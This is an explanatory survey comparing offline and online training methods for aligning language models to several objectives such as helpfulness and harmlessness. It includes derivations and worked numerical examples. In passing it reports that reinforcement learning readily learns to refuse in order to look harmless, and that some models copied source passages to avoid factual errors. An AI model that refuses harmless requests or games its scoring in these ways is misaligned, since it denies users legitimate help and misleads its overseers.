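# Offline versus online training for multi-objective preference alignment

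## Training one model for several objectives, and what offline and online mean

Multi-objective preference alignment trains a language model to serve several goals at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, when those goals sometimes conflict. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to continue text, and it usually relies on annotators who compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers can train the model on a fixed collection of these comparisons (offline training) or score new responses that the model writes during training (online training). Most offline methods derive from direct preference optimisation (DPO). The best-known online methods use reinforcement learning, particularly the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm. Researchers disagree about whether offline or online training works better, partly because each term covers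 several separate choices.

Goals can conflict even on ordinary prompts. One question in BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, asks which animals a person can hunt for fun. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) records how a single model answered it under different instructions. The model listed deer, ducks, elk and bear when instructed to prioritise only helpfulness, but apologised and declined to answer when instructed to prioritise only harmlessness. With the two goals weighted equally, it gave a list and added advice about licences and local law. A judge of helpfulness will rank the plain list above the refusal and a strict judge of harmlessness will do the opposite, so no single ranking of those two responses can agree with both judges.

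### Weights, trade-offs and the Pareto front

Researchers give each response a score on every objective. The scores normally come from reward models, one per objective, which learn from human comparisons. For a prompt x and a response y, the scores form a reward vector r(x, y). A weight vector w, made of non-negative numbers that sum to one, sets how much each objective counts. Linear scalarisation combines the scores into one number, the weighted sum w·r(x, y). Suppose the list of animals scores 8 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and the refusal scores 1 and 9. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the list scores higher, 7.0 to 2.6, but swapping the weights puts the refusal ahead, 7.4 to 4.0.

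Users differ in the weights they want, so the thing to judge is the whole set of trade-offs that a training method can deliver. Here are four imaginary models, with scores averaged over many prompts:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

B beats D on both objectives, so B dominates D and nobody has a reason to choose D. Among A, B and C, a model that scores higher than another on one objective always scores lower on the other, so these three form the Pareto front of the set.

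Hypervolume summarizes a front as one number, the area covered together by the rectangles between a fixed reference point, here (0, 0), and each model. A contributes 9 × 2 = 18. B adds 7 × 4 = 28 above A's rectangle, and C adds 3 × 2 = 6 above B's, which brings the total to 52. D adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside B's. Without B, the total would fall to 42. With three objectives, the area becomes a volume. Hypervolume depends on the reference point and the scale of each reward, so researchers can use it to rank methods within one experiment, but it means little across experiments.

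Linear scalarisation with all weights positive selects a point on the Pareto front, as Lee and colleagues note, but there may be other points on the front that no weights would select. In the same example, D would be on the front without B, because neither A nor C beats it on both objectives. Yet no weights would select D, because its weighted sum is always 5, while at least one of A and C always has a weighted sum of 5.5 or more.

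*MGDA-Decoupled*, a proposal for multi-objective DPO without reward models, raises another objection to the weighted sum, that fixed weights systematically under-serve objectives that are harder to optimise. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* instead maximises one primary objective while keeping the others above set thresholds. Most of the methods compared in the offline–online debate still use weighted sums, which at least gives them a common target.

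### The objective both sides share

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, wrote that target down for the multi-objective case. The policy π is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. For a given weight vector w, training should find the policy that maximises

E[ w·r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where the average runs over prompts x and over responses y that π itself writes. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the reference model π_ref, which is normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. A large β keeps the policy close to home; a small one lets it chase reward.

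The penalty matters because reward models are reliable only on text similar to their training data, and a policy that drifts too far can produce poor responses that score highly. Drift also complicates comparisons, since one method may reach a higher reward just by drifting further than another. Zhou and colleagues therefore plotted reward against KL divergence, as well as one reward against the other.

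Multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF) optimises this objective with reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues' method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), instead trains on a fixed dataset and adds the other objectives to the DPO loss as a margin. The two methods have the same optimum in theory, but differ in how they try to reach it with finite data and imperfect reward models.

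### From comparisons to the DPO loss

Human annotators rarely give scores. They give comparisons, and a model from 1952 by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry connects the two. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward and that the probability of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P( y₁ preferred to y₂ ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. To fit a reward model, developers adjust it until the choices that annotators actually made become as probable as possible. Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes nothing. DPO depends on that fact.

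*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives a way to train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The derivation, for a single reward r, takes three steps.

1. Solve the KL-penalised objective on paper. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with its reward: π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x). The normalising term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to compute.
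2. Turn the equation round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).
3. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses and cancels in the subtraction.

What remains is a formula for human choices that contains only the policy and the reference model. Write y⁺ for the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ for the other. Maximising the probability of the recorded choices then means minimising the DPO loss:

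L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are one and the loss on every pair is log 2. Each update then makes y⁺ more probable and y⁻ less probable, with the largest steps on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. Training needs no sampling and no separate reward model. However, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no theoretical guarantee of how much expected reward rises when the DPO loss falls.

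PPO optimises the same objective by trial and error. The policy generates a response, the reward models score it, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty from the weighted score. A second network, the critic, predicts this score. The update makes the words of a response more probable if it scored higher than predicted and less probable if it scored lower. Because a single sample could change the policy too much, PPO clips the objective, which removes the gain from moving far from the policy that generated the batch. After a few updates, the policy generates a new batch. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) identifies the critic as PPO's main extra burden in computation and memory. Newer related methods omit it, including group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response with the average of a group of responses to the same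 prompt.

### Four choices behind two words

Comparisons of offline and online training usually set DPO on a dataset against PPO with reward models. These two methods differ in several ways at once, so when they perform differently, the results alone don't show which of those differences is responsible.

The most literal difference between offline and online training is where the responses come from. In offline training they come from a fixed dataset, which a different model may have written, and in online training the current policy writes them. Lanchantin and colleagues also tested settings in between. A copy of the model wrote the training responses, and they refreshed that copy every s updates. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline when the copy never changes, and they also tried values of 5, 10 and 100. Because of such intermediate cases, *BPO* (2024) separates two terms that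 many authors treat as one. It calls a method online if it learns from responses that intermediate versions of the model wrote, and on-policy only if it consistently uses responses from the version now in training. By that standard, much "online" work is only roughly on-policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) adds that many such methods collect data in batches between updates and are, strictly speaking, only partially online. Even a dataset that the starting model wrote becomes off-policy as soon as training changes the model.

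Methods also differ in who judges the responses and when. In plain DPO, people judge the pairs before training begins, while in MORLHF, reward models score responses during training. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the current policy generates two responses at each step, and a larger language model, prompted to act as an annotator, picks the better one for a DPO update. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar loop, except that a reward model compares the two responses and returns a probability of winning instead of picking the better one.

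The judge may explain part of the benefit that people credit to fresh responses. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, investigated why iterative DPO, which alternates between generating responses and training on them, tends to beat offline DPO. Controlled experiments suggested that the advantage comes from the explicit preference model used in the iterative procedure. When Zhang added such a judge to an offline method, the method performed comparably to iterative DPO with about 42% less training time. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, instead emphasized the sampling of responses. Testing either claim requires varying the judge and the sampling separately.

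When a model is trained for several objectives, each response needs a score on every objective, but the human labels for different objectives are usually in separate datasets with different prompts. BeaverTails is an exception, because its annotators labelled each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Without such a dataset, reward models have to supply the missing scores, even in methods described as offline.

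Methods also differ in their loss. DPO uses a contrastive loss, which makes one response more likely relative to another. PPO and GRPO use policy gradients, which make a response more or less likely according to its score. A supervised loss simply trains the model to imitate selected responses. A contrastive loss works with pairs from any source, so Tang and colleagues could compare online and offline training using the same loss and changing only the sampling. Lanchantin and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the responses fresh and changing the loss. On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, online DPO and GRPO both brought an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to between 58% and 59%, against 53.7% for offline DPO. This result is for a single objective, but it is a good reason not to credit reinforcement learning with the gains from online training. The loss and the source of responses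 are not fully independent, because policy-gradient methods can use only samples that are fresh or slightly stale.

The last choice, how many models to train, arises only with several objectives. The most direct way to apply the shared objective is to train one model per weight vector, but the number of models grows quickly. If weights move in steps of 0.1, two objectives give 11 weight vectors, three give 66 and four give 286. Rewarded Soups instead trains one model per objective and averages their parameters in the proportions the user wants. A single prompt-conditioned policy can also cover every weight vector by taking the weights as part of its input. Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, opens the prompt with an instruction to be, say, 80% harmless and 20% helpful, and trains with PPO on the matching weighted reward. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta,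 Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar prefix with a DPO loss. The policy generates two responses, reward models score both on every objective, and the response with the higher weighted sum is treated as preferred. Rewards-in-Context, a supervised method, puts target scores in the prompt instead of weights and alternates between imitation and a new selection of high-scoring responses.

Here is how the main methods stand on all four choices.

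| Method | Source of responses | Judge, and when | Loss | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO, from Zhou and colleagues | Fixed dataset | Human labels on one objective and frozen reward models on the rest, all applied to the dataset's responses | Contrastive, with a margin | One per weight vector |
| MORLHF | Current policy | Frozen reward models, during training | Policy gradient | One per weight vector |
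| Online DPO, from Guo and colleagues | Current policy | A prompted language model, during training | Contrastive | One, with no weight vector |
| Multi-objective online DPO, from Gupta and colleagues | Current policy | Frozen reward models, during training | Contrastive | One for all weight vectors |
| MAESTRO, from Lee and colleagues | Current policy | Frozen reward models, during training | Policy gradient | One for all weight vectors |
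| Rewards-in-Context | Fixed dataset, then the model's own responses | Frozen reward models, before each round | Supervised | One for all trade-offs |

### Fresh responses, old judgements

Most of the online methods in the table generate new responses but still rely on human judgements collected offline. They score the responses with frozen reward models, which were trained on annotators' earlier comparisons and are not updated while the method runs. These models therefore score responses that no annotator has seen. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this arrangement as typical.

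A fully online procedure would keep collecting preference labels from people during training. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) formalises this as adding a newly labelled pair of the model's own responses to the dataset in every round. Guo and colleagues consider this infeasible in most real applications because of the cost of human labels. They also observe that with a frozen reward model, the policy learns from its own responses, but distribution shift remains because the reward model has to score text unlike the text it was trained on. Their prompted annotator needs no reward model and supplies a new judgement at every step, but it is still a substitute for people. Its choices matched human ones in about 70% of cases.

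The advantage of online training is less obvious in alignment than in a board game, where a program that plays more games learns more about what wins because the rules give a true result each time. Tang and colleagues stress that in alignment, the reward model used in online training learns from the same comparisons that offline training uses directly. Sampling more responses therefore adds no new information about what people prefer.

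## The case for training on a fixed preference dataset

Supporters of offline training start from the point that sampling adds no information about what people prefer. If the comparisons already contain everything the annotators revealed, a developer can fit the language model to them directly and skip reinforcement learning. Supporters also claim that offline training is more than a low-compute approximation, because Zhou and colleagues proved that MODPO has the same optimum as MORLHF for every weight vector. MODPO approaches that optimum with a classification loss, so it needs neither sampling nor a critic.

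Any extra compute or instability from reinforcement learning matters more with several objectives than with one, because it recurs in the separate training run for each weight vector. Zhou and colleagues argue that conflicts between the objectives make the instability worse.

The shared optimum requires that annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, that the scores for the other objectives are correct, and that the dataset covers the responses the trained policy will favour. Supporters of online training mostly dispute that the last condition holds.

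### How MODPO fits several objectives into one loss

In an example with two objectives, annotators have compared pairs of responses for helpfulness, and a reward model scores harmlessness. The derivation follows DPO's, with one extra step to separate the two objectives.

1. Link the weighted reward to the best policy. DPO's formula holds for any reward, including a weighted sum: w_help r_help(x, y) + w_harm r_harm(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).
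2. Isolate the reward that the annotators judged: r_help(x, y) = (1 / w_help) · [ β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x) − w_harm r_harm(x, y) ].
3. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula for the helpfulness choice. Z(x) cancels, as it did in DPO.
4. Replace the true harmlessness reward, which nobody knows, with the reward model's score. Then maximise the probability of the recorded choices.

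The result is the MODPO loss:

L = −E[ log σ( ( Δ_policy − w_harm Δ_harm ) / w_help ) ]

Δ_policy is the difference inside the DPO loss, which is β log(π / π_ref) for y⁺ minus the same term for y⁻. Δ_harm is the reward model's score for y⁺ minus its score for y⁻. The margin is w_harm Δ_harm / w_help. With more than two objectives, the margin sums the weighted gaps for every objective except the one with human labels. When w_help is 1, the margin is zero and the loss reduces to plain DPO. When w_help is close to 0, dividing by it magnifies everything inside the brackets.

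The harmlessness term has a minus sign, even though the aim is to reward harmlessness, because the policy has to represent both objectives while the label concerns only helpfulness. Subtracting the harmlessness part leaves the part that the label should explain. Zhou and colleagues also proved that, whatever the margin, every possible reward still has a policy that represents it.

In this example, β is 0.1 and both weights are 0.5. An annotator finds y⁺ more helpful, but the reward model scores it 2 points lower on harmlessness, as might happen with the list of animals and the refusal. Before the first update, the policy equals the reference model, so Δ_policy is 0. The logit, the value inside σ, is (0 − 0.5 × (−2)) / 0.5 = 2, and the loss is about 0.13. If y⁺ instead scores 2 points higher on harmlessness, the logit is −2 and the loss is about 2.13. Plain DPO would start with a loss of about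 0.69 in both cases.

The untrained policy in effect treats the two responses as equally good overall. In the first pair, y⁺ is 2 points less harmless, so a tie would mean that it is 2 points more helpful, which is consistent with the annotator's choice. In the second pair, a tie would mean that y⁺ is 2 points less helpful, which contradicts the annotator's choice. The loss is therefore high, and the first update pushes the policy towards y⁺ about seven times as hard as in the first pair.

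| Harmlessness gap | Logit at the start | Loss at the start | Best Δ_policy if the true helpfulness gap is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 0.13 | 0 |
| +2 | −2 | 2.13 | 2 |

The last column gives the weighted sum of the two gaps, which is the value training should reach. In the first row, the reference model is already right. A single label favouring y⁺ still moves the model towards y⁺, but about 12% of annotators would choose the other response, and their labels produce less frequent but larger updates that cancel the rest. In the second row, a Δ_policy of 2 at β = 0.1 means a change of 20 in log-probability. Over a response of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), this amounts to making each token about 10% more probable.

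Training has two stages. First, developers train the margin reward models on the other objectives' data, or download existing ones. They do this only once, however many weight vectors they use. Second, they train one language model per weight vector with the loss above. In the safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues used DPO for the first stage too, on the harmlessness labels. The resulting model's log-probability ratio served as the harmlessness reward. The model itself served as the end of the front where helpfulness has zero weight, since the MODPO loss divides by that weight and can't be used there.

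The method can be used even when no objective has human comparisons. A developer can label pairs at random and treat the labels as a dummy objective. Random labels favour no response over another, so they do not affect the optimum, and only the margin guides the model's training.

### MODPO against reinforcement learning

The original comparison, from 2023, used the small open models of that time. For safety alignment, Zhou and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model, and used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails. They trained with six helpfulness weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and with β at 0.1 and 0.5.

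In the main test, the researchers used two public reward models, trained on the full BeaverTails data, as stand-ins for the true objectives. They relabelled the 10,000 examples with these models and later used them to score the trained policies. MODPO's fronts were at least as good as MORLHF's at both values of β. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, while MORLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. The researchers suggest that this is because a policy can become harmless simply by refusing to answer, which reinforcement learning easily learns to do. At β = 0.1, the two methods reached similar rewards with similar drift from the reference model. At β = 0.5, MODPO's lead was clearer, but it drifted slightly further.

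The researchers then trained on the actual human labels and used GPT-4 to judge the outputs for harmlessness and GPT-3.5 to judge them for helpfulness. MODPO again produced the better Pareto front. Training each MODPO model also took less than a third of the GPU time needed for a MORLHF model. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that no people judged the outputs in either test.

The second task was long-form question answering, in which a LLaMA-7B model answers from a given Wikipedia passage. Zhou and colleagues paired overall human preference with each of relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, using four weights and β = 0.5. MODPO beat MORLHF in all three pairings, most clearly on relevance and factual accuracy. The reward models for those two objectives give only +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, which may have made the reinforcement learning updates noisier. MODPO also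 beat MORLHF in a test with three objectives at once. Some models with a heavy weight on accuracy learned to copy passages from the source text, which avoids factual errors but does little to improve the answer.

These experiments favored MODPO, partly because Alpaca-7B, the reference model in the safety tests, had written the BeaverTails responses. The offline dataset was therefore on-policy at the start of training, which is about as good as a fixed dataset gets. A developer who downloads comparisons of other models' responses starts with data that is further from on-policy.

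The second is that the reward models used in training also scored the question-answering fronts. Those fronts can't show whether higher scores meant better answers, so any over-optimisation would count as success. This also favoured MORLHF, arguably more than MODPO, because PPO maximises exactly those scores. MORLHF still did worse, which suggests that PPO was optimising poorly on this task. The result is good evidence that MODPO is easier to get working, but weaker evidence about what well-tuned reinforcement learning can achieve.

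### Using only the comparisons

MODPO still needs a reward model for every objective but one. Zhou and colleagues tested two of the simpler options available when a dataset, such as BeaverTails, has human comparisons on all objectives.

DPO loss weighting computes a separate DPO loss from each objective's labels and minimises the weighted sum. It needs no reward model, but it doesn't optimise quite the same target as MODPO and MORLHF. If many annotators judge a pair on both objectives, the weighted loss is lowest when the policy matches the weighted average of the choice probabilities for the two objectives, whereas MODPO and MORLHF use the weighted average of the rewards.

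The two averages differ most when one response wins by a wide margin. Suppose response A is 1 point more helpful than B but 4 points less harmless, and the weights are equal. Annotators then choose A about 73% of the time for helpfulness and 2% for harmlessness. These rates average about 37%, which corresponds to a reward gap of −0.5, but the weighted average of the actual gaps is −1.5. Loss weighting therefore moves the policy away from the harmful response only a third as far as it should.

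DPO soups apply the parameter averaging of Rewarded Soups to models trained with DPO, so two training runs cover every weighting of two objectives. This relies on the assumption that averaging the parameters produces the policy that is best for the averaged rewards. An appendix to *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* gives a counterexample in which both starting models are optimal but the averaged model is not.

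In the safety tests, MODPO consistently beat both alternatives. Zhou and colleagues think it beat loss weighting partly because it learns one objective at a time, while loss weighting fits two noisy sets of labels at once.

### One model that reads its targets

MODPO and loss weighting produce one model per weight vector. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) replaces these models with a single policy conditioned on the prompt. The prompt contains target scores instead of weights, for example a tag that sets the helpfulness target to 5 out of 5.

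Training again has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate responses whose ratings appear as tags in the prompt. In the DPO stage that follows, each response gets a weighted total across the objectives, and the one with the higher total becomes the preferred response, y⁺. An objective without a tag adds its rating to the total, while an objective with a tag subtracts a penalty for the distance between its rating and the target.

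Suppose two responses are both rated 4 for honesty, but the first is rated 5 for helpfulness and the second 3. If the prompt has no tag specifying a target rating, the first response is preferred. If the tag asks for a helpfulness of 3, the second is preferred because it meets the target exactly. The same pair can therefore provide opposite preferences under different prompts, which lets a fixed dataset train a steerable model.

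Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 114,000 examples in the first stage and 120,000 preference pairs in the second. GPT-4 then scored the model's answers from 1 to 10 on three benchmarks, one each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The harmlessness benchmark used 200 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving unsafe answers. Their method averaged 7.69 across the three benchmarks, compared with 6.38 for DPO and 5.92 for PPO on the same alignment data.

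The 7.69 comes from using a different tag on each benchmark, so it describes no single setting of the model:

| Tag in the prompt | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| Best tag for each benchmark | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

With the same tag for every prompt, the best average is 6.71. That beats DPO and PPO but only equals Curry-DPO, a DPO variant that trains on the objectives in successive rounds. The larger gain depends on someone choosing the right tag for each prompt. A user asking for help with an essay may well choose it, but a person attempting a jailbreak has no reason to request harmlessness, so the developer would have to set the tag in such cases.

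These results are more favourable to the method when judged as a set of trade-offs. In the rows with a single tag, one model's harmlessness score ranges from 3.37 to 7.30, a range that ordinary DPO and PPO models can't offer. However, Guo and colleagues compared this range with single DPO and PPO models, not with fronts made by training either method at several weights.

### Thresholds instead of weights

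Users also find it hard to predict what weights such as "0.6 helpful and 0.4 safe" will mean in practice. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (MOPO) replaces the weights with minimum levels for the secondary objectives, so a developer can ask for the most helpful model whose responses are harmless enough.

MOPO measures each objective by the probability that the policy's response beats one from the model that supplied the comparison responses. It maximises this probability for the primary objective, less a KL penalty, subject to minimum levels for the secondary objectives. Each secondary objective has a multiplier, λ, which the algorithm raises if the policy falls below that objective's minimum, so that the objective counts for more in the next update. For any fixed set of multipliers, the solution has the same form as with a weighted sum: the policy favours responses in proportion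 to an exponential of the primary preference plus λ times the secondary ones. But instead of choosing the weights, the developer sets the minimum levels, and the algorithm searches for weights that meet them.

MOPO does all of this using the fixed dataset. It calculates the ratio of each recorded response's probability under the ideal policy to its probability under the reference model, then trains the language model to imitate the responses, weighted by these ratios. Because estimates from a finite dataset can be too optimistic, MOPO requires a pessimistic estimate of each secondary objective to meet the minimum level.

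In practice nobody knows which minimum levels are achievable, so the algorithm periodically resets them to a fraction of what a recent version of the policy achieved. It also replaces the reference model with that recent version. This weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the starting model, so part of the gain in reward may come from the policy moving further from that model.

MOPO outperformed MODPO by a wide margin, but it didn't beat every rival on every objective. On a dialogue task with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.48 for helpfulness and 0.46 for harmlessness on normalised scales, against 0.32 and 0.33 for MODPO. Rewards-in-Context was much closer, scoring lower on helpfulness (0.41) but slightly higher on harmlessness (0.47). With three objectives and a different 7-billion-parameter model, MOPO scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. PARM,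 which guides generation with a preference-conditioned reward model, scored lower on the first two but higher on harmlessness, at 0.23.

### When the gradients disagree

Some offline methods published in 2026 keep the separate DPO losses and change how training combines them. Each loss has a gradient, the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest, and a training step moves the opposite way. When two gradients conflict, a step based on their weighted sum can reduce one loss while raising the other, even if a different step would reduce both.

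In a model with only two parameters, the gradients might be (3, 1) for the helpfulness loss and (−1, 1) for the harmlessness loss, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted gradient is then (2.2, 1). To first order, a step against it changes the harmlessness loss in proportion to −(−1 × 2.2 + 1 × 1) = 1.2, so that loss goes up. A step against (0, 1) would have lowered both losses.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique called conflict-averse gradient descent. Its method, RACO, starts from the weighted gradient and searches within a limited distance of it for the update that makes the smallest gain across the objectives as large as possible. In the two-parameter example, with the limit at 0.4 times the length of the weighted gradient, the corrected gradient is about (1.52, 1.68). Both losses now fall, though the helpfulness loss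 still falls much faster, in line with the weights.

The correction can give too much influence to an objective the user considers less important. If a user weights helpfulness at 0.8 and harmlessness at 0.2, the search might still produce a correction that is 30% helpfulness gradient and 70% harmlessness gradient. RACO therefore clips each share so that it doesn't exceed the user's weight. This turns 0.3 and 0.7 into 0.3 and 0.2, a mix of 60% and 40%. Chen and colleagues found that clipping mattered most when the weights were unequal, such as 0.8 and 0.2.

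RACO provably settles only at critical points of the weighted DPO loss, where the gradient of that loss is zero. Its corrections therefore don't override the user's weights, but this also limits what the method can fix. DPO loss weighting aims for the same kind of point, so RACO also averages choice probabilities instead of rewards. Its advantage has to come from taking a better path through training or from settling at a better critical point.

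The experiments suggest that the route matters. In a dataset of 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, the better summary was also the longer one in 60% of cases, so quality and conciseness often conflicted. RACO had the outermost front with both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all the methods improved the Llama model's quality, but only RACO also improved its conciseness. This comparison measured how strongly the trained model favoured the winning summary in held-out pairs, which is close to what DPO trains directly and doesn't involve the model's own writing. A separate test scored newly generated summaries of 2,000 posts, and RACO again had the better front, this time between quality and faithfulness to the source.

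RACO's results on BeaverTails were more mixed. Across four models, its responses won between 53% and 77% of comparisons against two other offline methods with a helpfulness weight of 0.8, and between 47% and 71% with equal weights. The judge, GPT-5.1, was told to put harmlessness first, which counts against a method that gives up a little harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness.

*MGDA-Decoupled* addresses the same conflicts but takes no weights from the user. It builds on the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which finds the shortest mixture of the gradients. In the two-parameter example, that is one quarter of the first gradient plus three quarters of the second, or (0, 1), which improves both objectives equally. However, MGDA stalls when an objective is nearly solved, because that objective's gradient is tiny and makes up almost all of the shortest mixture. The new method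 divides each gradient by its objective's current loss before choosing the proportions, then applies those proportions to the original gradients. This gives more of the update to an objective with a large remaining loss and a shallow gradient, which probably has the furthest to go.

The tests used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with ratings for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with the best-rated ones in the dataset. For Gemma-2-2b-it, the win rate minus the loss rate rose by 2.3 percentage points over the starting model, the only statistically significant overall gain among the five methods tested. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the gain was 4.7 points, and the other methods also produced significant gains.

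Those gains are small, partly because the starting models had already been through instruction tuning and partly because the four objectives rarely conflict. For example, an honest answer is usually also truthful. The method also produces only one balanced model, a single point on the Pareto front, so users can't choose a different trade-off. Gradient balancing isn't exclusive to offline training either, since GAPO uses a version of MGDA with reinforcement learning.

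### How often offline methods have faced online ones

| Method | How the trade-off is set | Separate reward models needed | Online method in the same experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | Weight vector | For all objectives but one | MORLHF, across a range of weights |
| DPO loss weighting and DPO soups | Weight vector | None | MORLHF, in the MODPO safety tests |
| Controllable Preference Optimization | Target scores in the prompt | None | One PPO model |
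| MOPO | Minimum levels | None | Reinforcement learning on one reward at a time |
| RACO | Weight vector | None | None |
| MGDA-Decoupled | By the algorithm | None | None |

Only the MODPO experiments compare offline Pareto fronts with those from multi-objective reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out online methods because, they argue, methods that need sampling aren't directly comparable with fully offline ones. Leaving them out is reasonable for a developer who has already decided against sampling, but it leaves open whether that decision was right.

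*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* offers an indirect argument for offline training. It uses Rewards-in-Context as a baseline because earlier work found it better than MORLHF, so a method that matches or beats Rewards-in-Context should also beat MORLHF. MOPO's large lead over MODPO similarly suggests that it would beat MORLHF, which MODPO had matched in 2023. But these results come from different base models, datasets and reward scales, and a ranking from one experiment may not hold in another. Results from the newer methods are good evidence that offline training has improved since MODPO, but they don't settle whether it has improved relative to online training, which has also changed since 2023.

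## The case for on-policy reinforcement learning

Online training has also changed since 2023, mainly by needing fewer models. MORLHF, which MODPO matched that year, trains a separate model for every weight vector. Several newer methods use reinforcement learning to train one prompt-conditioned policy for all weight vectors.

Supporters of on-policy reinforcement learning argue that a model should learn from judgements of what it currently writes. During training, a model can pick up new habits, such as refusing harmless questions, and a dataset collected beforehand may contain no examples of them. If the model generates its own training responses, these habits appear in the next batch, where a good reward model can penalise them.

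The case for on-policy training is stronger with several objectives than with one. A prompt-conditioned policy answers the same question differently at different objective weights, so it needs feedback on the answers it gives at each weight vector. Most responses in offline datasets come from models that were not given objective weights.

Reinforcement learning can also use any score, including one that doesn't come from comparisons. The score can come from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem or counts the words in a response. Offline methods can apply the same program to recorded responses, but if every recorded answer to a problem is wrong, they have no correct answer to learn from.

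### One MORLHF step with PPO

In this example, helpfulness and harmlessness each have a weight of 0.5. The settings are those of Lee and colleagues.

1. Sample. The policy responds to a batch of 64 prompts.
2. Score. Each reward model scores every complete response. Suppose one response scores 6 for helpfulness and 7 for harmlessness.
3. Weight. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.5.
4. Subtract the KL penalty. Suppose the response's log-probability is 5 higher under the policy than under the reference model. With β at 0.2, the penalty is 1, which leaves 5.5.
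5. Estimate the advantage. The critic, also called the value model, predicted 4.5, so the response did 1 point better than expected.
6. Update. The policy makes the response more probable, within limits.

Step 5 also has to divide the credit among the tokens of the response. The training code charges the KL penalty token by token and adds the weighted score at the last token. Before each token, the critic predicts the total reward still to come. Write r_t for the reward at token t and V_t for the prediction just before it. The surprise at that token is δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t, and the advantage adds up this surprise and the later ones:

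A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 1, the sum is the actual total minus the prediction, which is right on average but noisy. With λ = 0, only the next change in the prediction counts, which reduces the noise but makes the result depend heavily on the critic. The value used here, 0.95, is a compromise close to λ = 1.

Step 6 uses the ratio ρ_t, the token's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximises the average of

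min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 0.8, 1.2) A_t )

where clip keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. If a token had a probability of 10% and its advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once the probability reaches 12%. If its advantage is negative, there is nothing more to gain once the probability falls to 8%. This limit lets the training code make four passes over each batch, even though the responses are already slightly off-policy after the first update.

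With several rewards, the critic can have a separate output for each one. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each reward and combines them using the weights, A = Σ w_m A^(m). Because the calculation is linear, accurate predictions give the same result as weighting the rewards first. However, each output is easier to learn because it predicts one reward instead of a mixture that changes with the weights.

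### Removing the critic, or replacing the weights

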